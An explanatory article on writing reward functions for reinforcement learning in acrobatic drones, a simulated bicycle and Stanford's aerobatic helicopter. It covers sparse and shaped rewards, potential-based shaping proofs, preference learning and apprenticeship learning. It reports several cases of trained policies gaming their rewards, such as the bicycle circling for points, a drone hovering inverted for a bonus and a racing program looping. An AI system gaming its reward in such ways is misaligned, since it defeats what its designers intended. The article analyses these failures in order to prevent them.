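# Hand-written reward functions for agile and obstacle-avoiding robots, and learning from preferences as a remedy

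## What a reward function has to do, and three ways of writing one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. A formula called the reward function produces the score. Engineers have used this method to make robots walk, race and fly, usually with a reward function that a specialist wrote by hand. The formula is hard to write for a robot that has to turn a somersault or swerve round a post at speed, and mistakes in it show up in the robot's behaviour. Since the early 2010s, researchers have worked on an alternative in which a person compares short recordings of the robot's behaviour and a program infers a reward function from the comparisons.

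### A drone that has to fly a loop

A designer might want a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, to fly a loop, going up, over on its back, and down again to where it started. Drone pilots call this a power loop, and according to *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) they need many years of practice to fly it safely. Many times a second, the drone's computer receives the drone's position, speed, orientation and rate of rotation, and sends out a command that sets the total thrust and three turning rates. The policy is the rule that maps these observations to the command. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

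After each command, the reward function returns one number, the reward. The learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the sum of these rewards over time. A low reward at one moment is therefore acceptable if it leads to higher ones later. Most algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with delay, so they maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ (gamma) a little below 1. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly this manoeuvre with γ set to 0.995 and fifty commands a second. A reward one second away then counts for about 78 percent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for about 8 percent. With a much lower γ, the policy would have gained little from a climb that is rewarded only at the top.

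An untrained policy issues commands more or less at random and would soon wreck a real drone, so designers train it in a simulator. Merk and colleagues trained theirs for thirty million steps, about a week of uninterrupted flying at fifty steps a second, then loaded the finished policy onto a real drone. Simulated motors and sensors never quite match the real ones. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedies, which are to measure the real drone and put its values into the simulator, and to vary the physics and sensor noise at random during training so that the policy does not depend on one version of them. These remedies do not correct a faulty reward function, and a week of simulated flying gives the algorithm plenty of time to find any unwanted behaviour that the formula rewards.

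### Sparse, shaped and expert-tuned rewards

The simplest reward for the loop is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the drone completes the loop and 0 at every other moment. It follows a maxim from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved and leave the learner to work out how. Booth, Knox and colleagues quote this maxim in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* to show how seldom anyone follows it.

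A drone that issues random commands will practically never complete a loop, so every flight scores zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between policies. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the same difficulty for simulated dogfights, where the learner may never receive a reward at all. Booth and colleagues wrote that practitioners rarely use sparse rewards for this reason. Such rewards are less rare now. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites a series of recent robotics papers that rely on sparse rewards alone, although its own goal is a denser signal. A sparse reward can work when the policy already succeeds occasionally before training starts, but a policy learning a loop from scratch does not.

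A shaped reward also pays for partial progress. The designer might pay for height gained, or for tilting away from level, and now almost any two flights differ in score. But these payments express the designer's idea of how to fly a loop, and a policy may be able to collect them without flying one. Suppose the designer observes that every loop passes through an upside-down position and adds a small bonus for each inverted moment. A drone that rolls onto its back and stays there as long as it can will earn more of the bonus than a drone that passes through briskly. Such behaviour, which scores highly on the reward function while failing at what the designer wanted, is reward hacking. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera sees no dirt, and might simply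 cover the dirt up. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, hold that shaping tends to have this flaw in general, because it lets in people's biases about how to do a task. (One restricted form, potential-based shaping, pays only for changes in a fixed score of states and provably leaves the best policy as it was.)

Even a small misplaced reward can do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a toy problem with three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount M. After reaching the goal, the learner returns to the waiting state and usually stays there for a long time. If M is 100 and the wait lasts about 100 steps, the best policy is to go for the goal whenever possible, which earns roughly 1 point per step. Suppose the designer instead assigns the stepping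 stone a reward of 5, one twentieth of the goal's value, because it leads to the goal. By the designer's formula, staying on the stepping stone forever earns 5 points per step, while going on to the goal earns about 1. The policy that is best by this formula therefore never moves on, and by the true measure it loses a point at every step, the worst result possible in this problem. The result depends on the learner being able to reach the goal only rarely but stay on the stepping stone as long as it likes, so it doesn't apply to every shaped reward. The inverted drone meets the second condition only until it hits the ground.

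In practice designers answer such failures with more terms and more careful weights, and the result is an expert-tuned reward. The one that Merk and colleagues wrote for the power loop is short as these things go:

reward = 0.5 × (speed along a target circle) − 3 × (distance from the circle's plane) − (penalties for jerky commands)

They capped the speed that counts toward the reward, so flying faster than the cap earns nothing more. The reward also penalizes the high-frequency part of each command, with a weight of 0.008 for the turning rates and 0.0001 for the thrust. Nobody could derive these weights from the idea of a loop. The weights multiply quantities in different units, so a ratio of thirty thousand between two of them means little. The way to find out whether a weight of 3 is too large is to train a policy and watch it fly.

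Reward design is laborious. Shi and Knox say that even experts commonly do it by trial and error, and Sun and colleagues found no systematic guideline for quadrotors, only heuristic tuning and expert knowledge. At least part of the work has to be repeated for each new manoeuvre, because a term that rewards speed along a circle doesn't help with a barrel roll. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on aerobatics with models of two jet aircraft, reports that most of the effort went into adjusting the weights for each manoeuvre, since a search over the learning algorithm's own settings could take up to a week.

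How much has to be redone depends on the design. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries* (2026) uses one formula for all its manoeuvres and confines the differences to a single factor, which is a constant for a flip. The shared factors score how closely the drone tracks a target position, velocity and rate of rotation, which the designer still has to supply. The formula multiplies the factors, so a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another.

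### Why a loop is harder to score than a destination

If the task is to reach a place, the distance to that place is a fair measure of success, and the route matters little. But a loop ends where it began, so a drone that hovers for three seconds finishes in the same position as one that has flown a perfect circle. The final position doesn't show whether the drone succeeded, so the score has to depend on the order, speed and smoothness of its movements. Merk and colleagues name smoothness, timing and style as the things people care about in acrobatic flight and find hard to put into a formula.

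The standard form of reward makes this worse. A Markovian reward depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before, and at the bottom of the circle the drone's state just before a loop can be identical to its state just after. Even "1 for a completed loop" therefore needs some record of progress, which the designer has to add to the state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that the limitation is a general one: some tasks have no Markovian reward that expresses them, whether one defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies or as a ranking of whole courses of behaviour. One of their small cases has two states with two actions in each. The designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies are to be equally good and the best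 available, the second action must cost nothing in either state taken singly, and then it costs nothing in both together, so the forbidden policy ties for best. (A reward does exist for this case if the designer lets the acceptable policies differ in score.)

*Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) keeps track of order in a four-legged robot's backflip by dividing it into five stages (stand, sit, jump, air, land), with a rule for each transition. The robot passes from sitting to jumping, for instance, when its body drops below 25 centimetres. The stages are needed because jumping matters at the start of the flip and landing at the end, so the right balance of reward terms changes in mid-air. The velocity term penalises movement while the robot stands or lands, and rewards backward rotation during the jump and the flight. This makes each stage easier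 to think about, but the designer now has to consider five reward terms and five safety limits stage by stage, and has to know the stages of a good flip beforehand.

Speed also makes it harder to learn from a reward. In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) flew a drone through power loops that subjected it to accelerations of up to three times gravity. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* that even tiny errors in the control signals can cause catastrophic failure in such manoeuvres. Their policy issues a hundred commands a second. The command that spoils a loop may come well before the score drops, and the algorithm has to trace the drop back to that command.

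The aims also compete. A drone that must pass obstacles quickly can gain speed by taking more risk, so the formula has to weight one against the other, even if the designer has never thought about the trade-off. Wirth and colleagues point out that when the trade-off is unknown, the designer has to try different weightings and see which policies result. They add that an event that must never happen would strictly require an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms break down on infinite values, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite number.

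### A wrong description and an unlearnable one

A drone may fail to fly its loop for either of two reasons, which people often confuse. The reward may describe the wrong behaviour, as the bonus for inverted flight does, or it may describe the right behaviour but not guide the learner towards it, as the sparse reward does. Abel and colleagues, who take the distinction from earlier work, say that a reward both defines the task and provides the "bread crumbs" that guide the learner.

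We can tell the two apart by asking what a perfect learner with unlimited time would do. It would fly loops under the sparse reward, but it would hang upside down under a large enough bonus for inverted flight, and a better learning algorithm would only make that outcome more certain. Nobody can compute the best policy for a real drone, so in practice the evidence is indirect. A high score with bad behaviour suggests that the description is wrong, but a low score is inconclusive because the learner may be stuck.

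The remedies differ too. Han and colleagues kept their main reward sparse, giving it only when the drone passed a waypoint, with more for a closer match to the required position and tilt. They changed where the practice flights started. Many began just short of the waypoint, where success is easy, and then further back as the policy improved. This gives the learner a path without changing the description of the task. Shaping also gives it a path, but does so by changing the description, which is how the confusion arises. Booth and colleagues call such a reward function "overloaded" because it has to state the goal and guide the learning at once. A designer who adds a bonus because the drone is learning nothing may fix that problem but make the description wrong.

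### Comparing clips instead of writing formulas

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attribute part of the difficulty to the user having only an implicit understanding of the task. Someone who has watched a few drones fly can tell a clean loop from a clumsy one and still be unable to write down the difference. Learning from preferences makes use of that ability. The program shows a judge two clips of recorded behaviour, typically one or two seconds long, and the judge picks the better one. This choice is called a preference label. The program uses many such labels to train a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour and tends to score the preferred clips higher. The reward model then replaces the hand-written formula, the policy trains against it, and the improved policy supplies new clips for the judge.

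*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed the method at tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls a backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Wirth and colleagues expect that, with preferences, the designer will not have to choose arbitrary reward values, shape the reward or fix trade-offs in advance.

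In principle, the method can help with both problems. A judge who sees the drone hanging upside down can prefer the other clip, even if nobody has written a rule against it. The judge can also prefer half a loop to an aimless wobble, which gives the learner partial credit long before its first success. But that partial credit is still shaping, done implicitly by the judge. Marklund and colleagues show that if judges choose clips based on where the behavior seems to be heading, and the program treats those choices as judgments of the behavior in the clips, the learned reward function can reward an intermediate step for its own sake, just as a hand-written one does.

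The argument for using comparisons is that a judge can recognise good behaviour without being able to define it, and so does not have to list possible failures before training, as the designer of a penalty does. The first part is plausible, but the second holds only if a failure is visible in a clip the judge sees and the judge recognises it as a failure. OpenAI concedes the last condition, writing that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

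## A simulated bicycle that was paid to approach its goal

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), from the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, describes an early example of a shaped reward that went wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then to ride it to a distant goal. The program learned to balance without shaping. They added a shaped reward for the ride to the goal, but the first version made the bicycle ride in circles.

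### Learning to balance from falls alone

At each time step the program received the angle and turning speed of the handlebars, and the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean. It chose a push on the handlebars (left, right or none) and a shift of the rider's weight (two centimetres to either side, or none), which makes nine possible actions. The reward was sparse, at −1 when the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step. The task was to stay up for 1,000 seconds, or 2.8 kilometres of riding according to Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper that reuses the task.

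The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), keeps a table of Q-values. Q(s, a) estimates the discounted sum of rewards that follow if the program takes action a in state s. After every step, the algorithm moves this estimate part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The program can then favour actions with high Q-values.

It is hard to tell which action caused a fall. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) gives the example of a program that turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again, and then receives a penalty because the bicycle has fallen. Some of those turns may have helped. Sarsa(λ) gives each choice a trace that fades with every step, and divides the blame for a fall among the choices in proportion to their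 traces. With the settings Randløv reported for the bicycle (γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95), a trace halves about every eleven steps.

Progress was slow. In the first 151 rides of one run, the longest covered seven metres in about two and a half seconds. According to Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, learning took 1,700 practice rides.

The sparse reward worked here because every early ride ended in a fall and later falls are penalized less. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 1 counts for 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and for less than 0.01 if it is 500 steps away. Two bad rides of different lengths therefore get different scores, and the program can learn from the difference.

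### How often chance finds a success

A sparse reward for success gives no such early signal. Suppose a manoeuvre needs ten correct choices in a row, each from five options. A program that chooses at random gets all ten right with probability (1/5)¹⁰, or once in 9,765,625 tries on average. The drone that Merk and colleagues trained had thirty million steps of practice, enough for three million tries of ten choices each. At these odds, about three in four such training runs would end without a success.

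If the program instead got a signal after each choice showing whether it was right, it would need at most five tries per choice, or fifty in all. This reduction in the number of tries is the argument for shaping. In a real manoeuvre, many slightly different sequences of commands usually work, so a lucky success is more likely than in this example. But a real manoeuvre also tends to require more choices, which makes a lucky success less likely. At fifty commands a second, ten choices last only a fifth of a second, and a power loop takes much longer.

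Riding a bicycle to a distant goal poses a similar problem. The bicycle has to stay upright for the whole trip and head the right way, and a program that has only just learned to balance will seldom do both by accident.

### Circles at a profit

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes their account. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and they observed that their reward function did reward this behaviour.

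An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the goal is a kilometre away, and the reward function gives the bicycle 1 point for every metre it gets closer and deducts nothing when it moves away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points, once. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer during one half of the lap and 60 metres further away during the other half, so it earns about 60 points every lap. At 2.8 metres a second, each lap takes 67 seconds, and after 17 laps, or about 19 minutes, the bicycle has earned more than 1,000 points. The size of the circle hardly matters, because a larger one earns more per lap but takes proportionally longer.

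Riding straight earns 2.8 points a second while it lasts, compared with 0.9 for circling. With γ below 1, a perfect rider would head straight for the goal and start looping only when it was nearly there, unless the reward for arriving was worth more than further loops. Looping near the goal would still be reward hacking. The actual program circled at the start, probably because it could not hold a straight line, which Cook says the 1998 method never managed. The circling seems to have come from both a faulty reward and a program that had not finished learning to ride.

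If each metre lost subtracts a point, the lap earns 60 − 60 = 0. Randløv and Alstrøm traced the circling to the lack of this punishment, and then solved the combined task of balancing and riding to the goal. Cook writes that the program needed thousands more practice rides to learn to reach a goal, and that its riding still looked "rather drunken". Simulated bicycles ride better now. In *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model*, Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2026) trained one to follow slalom courses and change lanes at 2 to 7 metres a second.

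In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the fault without bicycle physics. Their learner moved on a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner, and earned a bonus of 1 for every step right or down. An episode ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken 10,000 steps. A direct route earns about forty bonuses, while alternating steps right and left for a whole episode earns 5,000. Over 100 episodes, the learner with this bonus got worse at reaching the goal because it had discovered such a cycle.

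The same fault later appeared in a racing game, where a trained program went round in circles. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented it. For the bicycle, comparisons between short clips might not have been enough. A lap takes at least 45 seconds, so a clip of one or two seconds shows only a bicycle heading towards the goal or away from it, and a judge who knows where the goal is will prefer the former. A reward model might then give +1 for each second spent heading towards the goal and −1 for each second spent heading away, so that a lap adds up to zero. It might equally give +2 and 0, so that every lap has a positive total. The rewards for the two headings differ by 2 in both versions, so both agree with every comparison between clips of equal length, and the judge's answers cannot determine which one the program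 learns.

### Paying only for the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the repair into a theorem. They start from a base reward R, which defines the task, and add a shaping reward F for each move from a state s to a state s′. The designer picks any function Φ (phi), called a potential, that gives every state a fixed score. The shaping reward must then have the form

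F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and γ is the discount factor of the task. This is potential-based shaping, and the theorem states that it leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was under R alone. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, F is then the number of metres gained, and it is negative when the bicycle loses ground.

When γ is 1, the payments cancel round any closed loop. If the bicycle passes through states A, B and C and returns to A, it receives

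[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. On a route that doesn't close, everything cancels except the last score and the first. The shaping therefore pays the same for every route between the same two states, whether direct or roundabout.

Klassen gives a small example with four states in a row and a goal at the end. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, a step forward and a step back together earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so a learner that does not discount future rewards can do better by moving back and forth forever than by finishing. If the four states are instead given potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back loses an extra 3, so the pair totals −2, as it did without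 shaping. This shaping adds 9 points both to a direct ride from the first state, which scores 106 instead of 97, and to a ride with one step back, which scores 104 instead of 95.

With γ below 1, the shaping rewards around a loop do not cancel exactly, but they still can't make one policy better than another. Over a loop of T steps that starts and ends in state s₀, their discounted sum is (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is generally not zero. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.99, and the bicycle can stand still 1,000 metres from the goal. It would receive 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points at every step. If it stood there forever, the discounted sum would be 1,000, and a bicycle that rides from the same place to the goal also receives a discounted total of 1,000 in shaping rewards. Both totals equal −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the bicycle starts.

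The proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, applies the same idea to Q-values. Let Q*(s, a) be the total that a learner can expect under the base reward if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the states s′ that may come next, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the average add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

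Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The middle terms on the right are F. If we write Q̂ for Q* − Φ, the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

which is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Its solution is unique, so the best values in the shaped task are the old ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action comes out on top.

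The identity holds for any policy, not just the best one. A policy that falls 3 points short of the best from a given state under the base reward also falls 3 points short under the shaped reward. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy. When γ is 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that yields no further reward, and that the potential of that state be 0.

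### The sense in which the condition is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward that isn't potential-based, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may lead to worse policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues say this applies when the designer has no knowledge of the task's dynamics, meaning the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next. Any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in some task, but not necessarily in the one the designer is working on.

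Harutyunyan and colleagues give a milder case, in which a learner has to balance a pole on a moving cart. They added a bonus, not potential-based, for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. It did much less damage than the bonus on the grid, because the aim was to keep going for as long as possible and a cycle of rewards did not interfere with that. The bonus still changed the best policy, because a perfectly upright pole is a complete success but earns no bonus.

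### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a designer can get the same effect by changing the initial Q-values instead of adding a shaping reward. He compares two learners that keep tables of Q-values. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. If both go through the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts.

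The proof is by induction. When the first learner moves from s to s′, its correction includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as an added reward. The second learner's correction includes the same quantity through its starting values, because the correction is the reward plus γ times the estimate for s′, minus the estimate for s. The two corrections are equal, so the tables still differ by exactly Φ, and the same argument applies at the next step. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, as in nearly all standard methods.

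A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which experience then corrects. The ideal guess would be the true value of every state under the best policy. Klassen remarks that learning would then be easy, but a designer who knew those values would hardly need to train anything. A poor guess can slow learning. According to Wiewiora, if a learner's starting values are too low, the time it needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. In a task without randomness, starting values that are too high keep the growth polynomial. The theorem guarantees where learning should end up, but not how long that takes.

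Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store their value estimates in a table. For continuous states, such as those of a real bicycle or drone, he says only that potential-based shaping may still offer some benefit and leaves the analysis to others.

Ng and colleagues tested potentials that anyone could write down without first solving the task. On one grid, each attempted move succeeded with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of moves remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. On another grid, the learner had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. The state also had to record which flags the learner already had, just as a drone's state must record how far it has got through a loop. They report that both kinds of potential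 substantially reduced learning time.

### The task still needs a base reward

The theorem preserves the best policy of the base reward, so the base reward has to be right already. Suppose the base reward for a flip is 1 when the robot lands on its feet after a full turn, and 0 otherwise. A designer can add a potential for height or for the angle turned, and the theorem guarantees that the robot will not do better by hanging upside down. But a clumsy flip earns the same 1 as a graceful one, and with γ below 1, the best policy is the quickest flip, however violent. A designer who wants a graceful flip has to include grace in the base reward.

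Designers of bicycle robots that perform stunts still write this part by hand. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its main term on the change in distance to a target point, a form that other researchers have since applied to scores learned from comparisons. The formula has no γ, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not strictly apply when training discounts future rewards. The term also serves a different purpose here, because progress along a guideline is part of the task rather than a hint about how to do it. It has a weight of 200, and a term for matching a set of key orientations has a weight of 150. The penalties have weights of 1 for rolling sideways, 0.1 for turning too fast and 3 for the square of any speed above 2.5 metres a second, with several smaller ones for abrupt or wasteful joint movements. *LineRides* (2026) also specifies the stunt with a guideline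 and key orientations, which training uses only to compute the reward.

Cook's experiments show what happens when the base reward is wrong. At every step, his controller used the simulator to try three actions (pushing the handlebars left, pushing them right, or not pushing), ran each simulation until the bicycle crashed, and took the action that scored best. When he rewarded staying upright, the bicycle almost stopped and kept its balance with stunts such as spinning the handlebars. When he rewarded speed, it swooped from side to side, because each swoop briefly made it faster. When he rewarded going straight, it went straight but soon fell over, because staying up would have required swerving. Potential-based shaping could not have fixed any of these behaviors. If the base reward is for staying upright and spinning the handlebars is the best way to do that, the theorem guarantees that it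 remains the best way after shaping.

Cook considered weighting the three rewards against one another, but he expected that finding the weights would become the real problem. Instead, he had people practise steering the simulated bicycle from a keyboard and asked them what they focused on, which turned out to be the angle of lean. From their answers he wrote a controller with two artificial neurons. The first turns the error in heading into a desired lean, and the second turns the error in lean into a push on the handlebars. The controller worked almost immediately and steered more precisely than the people whose descriptions he had used.

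## Helicopter aerobatics: copying a pilot instead of writing the manoeuvre down

Cook got his bicycle controller by asking people what they paid attention to while steering. Between 2006 and 2010, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and others at Stanford University used human skill more directly, by recording expert pilots as they flew a radio-controlled helicopter. They used the recordings to build a program that flew the same stunts, an approach they called apprenticeship learning. The helicopter was a competition model about 1.35 metres long. Two of its four controls tilted it forwards, backwards and sideways, one turned the nose, and one set the thrust of the main rotor, which could be reversed so that the helicopter could fly upside down.

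### A reward made of 24 penalties

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues reported the first flips, low-speed rolls and funnels that a computer had flown on a real helicopter. In a flip, the helicopter somersaults forward on the spot, and in a roll, it turns over sideways. In a funnel, it flies sideways round a circle, leaning steeply, with its nose or tail towards the centre.

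To build a simulator, they had their pilot, Ben Tse, move each control back and forth at varying speeds for five minutes of upright flight. From this recording they fitted a formula that predicts the helicopter's acceleration from its motion and the commands. They then wrote a target path for each stunt by hand, and a reward function that penalised departures from it:

reward = −(w₁e₁² + w₂e₂² + … + w₂₄e₂₄²)

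The 24 quantities e₁ to e₂₄ included the errors in position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, the size of each command, and the change in each command from a tenth of a second earlier. They also included running totals of past errors, which help the controller correct for a steady wind. The weights w set the trade-off between these quantities. Because the penalties were squared and the simulator was roughly linear close to any given path, a program could calculate the best controller without trial and error. The program simulated that controller, made a new linear approximation around the resulting path, and repeated the calculation.

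Abbeel and colleagues considered the right trade-off critical, and they had an algorithm that was meant to find it. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a demonstration to a reward function. It proposes weights, computes the policy that is best for them, compares the result with the pilot's flight and adjusts the weights. But the weights it proposed along the way were often unsafe to fly. The researchers therefore made the adjustments themselves, looking for the features in which the helicopter differed most from the pilot and raising or lowering those weights. (A car in a parking lot is more forgiving. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, had an algorithm infer the trade-offs from a few demonstrated drives.)

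For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights until the simulated helicopter could flip indefinitely. The real helicopter oscillated, but the pilot's flips did not, so they raised the penalty on changes in the commands, which gave them the final controller. The same weights worked for the roll. An hour is very little time for an expert to tune a reward. The pilot's recordings probably helped, because they could be used to work out which weight to change, and trial-and-error tuning usually has no such standard.

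The penalty on changing commands also caused trouble, because a flip needs some abrupt commands. To solve this, the researchers first planned the whole sequence of commands for a helicopter undisturbed by noise, then penalised only changes that were not in the plan.

Of the four stunts, the funnels were the most accurate compared with human flying. The helicopter flew twelve circuits with a root-mean-square position error (an average that gives extra weight to large errors) of 1.5 metres. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most.

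### Why a target path is hard to write

A funnel is easy to describe. The radius was 5 metres and the speed 5.3 metres a second, and the angle of lean θ follows from

tan θ = v² / (rg) = 5.3² / (5 × 9.81) ≈ 0.57

which gives about 30 degrees. The helicopter holds that lean all the way round.

A flip has no such steady state. The designer has to give a physically consistent position, orientation and set of speeds for every moment. No helicopter can follow the obvious description, turning over while staying in place, because the rotor pushes only along its own axis and nothing holds the helicopter up when its nose points straight down. If it spends half a second near that position, it falls more than a metre and has to climb back with reversed thrust while upside down. To write a path that allows for this, the designer needs to know how the helicopter behaves in the conditions where its behaviour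 is hardest to predict.

An unflyable target also makes the reward harder to get right, because the helicopter cannot bring every error to zero and the weights determine which errors it makes. The program may also fail to find a working controller. This happened at first with the flips and rolls, because the target was too far from anything the helicopter could do. The researchers had to start with a fictitious helicopter that followed the target automatically and change it into the real one in small steps.

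In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng rated their earlier funnels, flown from hand-written paths, as expert-level, but their flips and rolls as only novice-level. Every path they wrote for a stunt called the tic-toc failed. In the tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings quickly back and forth, like the pendulum of an upside-down clock, and its angle, thrust and movement in both directions all depend on one another.

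The university's press release, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), gives the same account and adds that the team found it difficult even to define the goal. They eventually defined good flying as "whatever an expert radio control pilot does at an airshow". This avoids the formula, but a program still has to work out from the recordings what the pilot was trying to do.

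### Finding the path the pilot meant to fly

Replaying the pilot's stick movements does not work, because the first gust of wind pushes the helicopter off the path the pilot flew. Using the recorded path as the target works better, because the controller can then correct for the wind. The helicopter can certainly fly this path, since it has already done so. Stanford University videos dated June 2007 show flips and rolls learned from a single demonstration.

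But a controller that follows one recording can at best repeat it, mistakes included. Coates, Abbeel and Ng, in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, concluded that learning from a single demonstration requires an "essentially optimal expert". Even a very good pilot drifts sideways during a series of flips. They proposed using several demonstrations, assuming that each goes wrong in a different way.

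Averaging the recordings moment by moment would not give a usable path. Suppose a flip takes one second and the pilot starts it half a second later in the second recording than in the first. When the helicopter is upside down in the first recording, it is still upright in the second, and the two orientations have no sensible average. Even if the recordings were aligned in time, the average of several flyable paths might not be flyable.

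Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, treated the recordings as noisy copies of one intended path that nobody had observed. Two equations express this:

z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + noise

Here z(t) is the helicopter's intended state at time t, together with the intended commands, and f is the formula from the simulator. The first equation therefore requires the intended path to obey the physics, at least roughly. In the second, y(j) is moment j of one recording, and τ(j) (tau) is the moment of the intended path it corresponds to. The intended path has twice as many moments as an average recording. From each recorded moment to the next, τ can advance by 1, 2 or 3. An advance of 2 is the normal pace, 1 means the pilot was flying slowly, and 3 means he was flying fast.

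The program must find both the path and the timing, and each is easy to estimate given the other. It first assumes that the pilot kept an even pace. From that timing, it estimates the most probable intended path and the size of the noise using a Kalman smoother, a statistical method that combines noisy measurements with a physical model. It then keeps the path fixed and finds the best timing for each recording with dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that matches words spoken at different speeds. It repeats the two steps until the answer stops changing. The result is not guaranteed to be the best possible, but Abbeel and colleagues found that the procedure worked very well in practice.

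The researchers added three things to this basic model. The first was a slowly changing offset for each recording, which let the program identify and remove sideways drift. The second was a correction to the physics that varies along the path. During the first 40 seconds of an airshow routine, the simulator's formula was wrong about vertical acceleration by one to two times gravity, and the program could locate these errors exactly once the recordings were aligned. The third was hand-written advice that a flip, a roll or a tic-toc should stay in one place and that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The program treats this advice as another noisy measurement, so the path can depart from it where the physics requires.

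The whole procedure for a new stunt went as follows:

1. The researchers recorded about 20 minutes of general flying and fitted a rough simulator, which served for every later stunt.
2. The pilot, now Garett Oku, flew the stunt about ten times, and they kept the best five or so recordings.
3. The program inferred the intended path, and then fitted a more accurate simulator for each part of it, relying mostly on recorded moments within a second or two of that part.
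4. The researchers chose a reward function that penalised departures from the inferred path, and the program calculated a controller. In flight it recalculated the next two seconds of control twenty times a second.
5. If the flight was not good enough, they added its data to the simulator and calculated the controller again.

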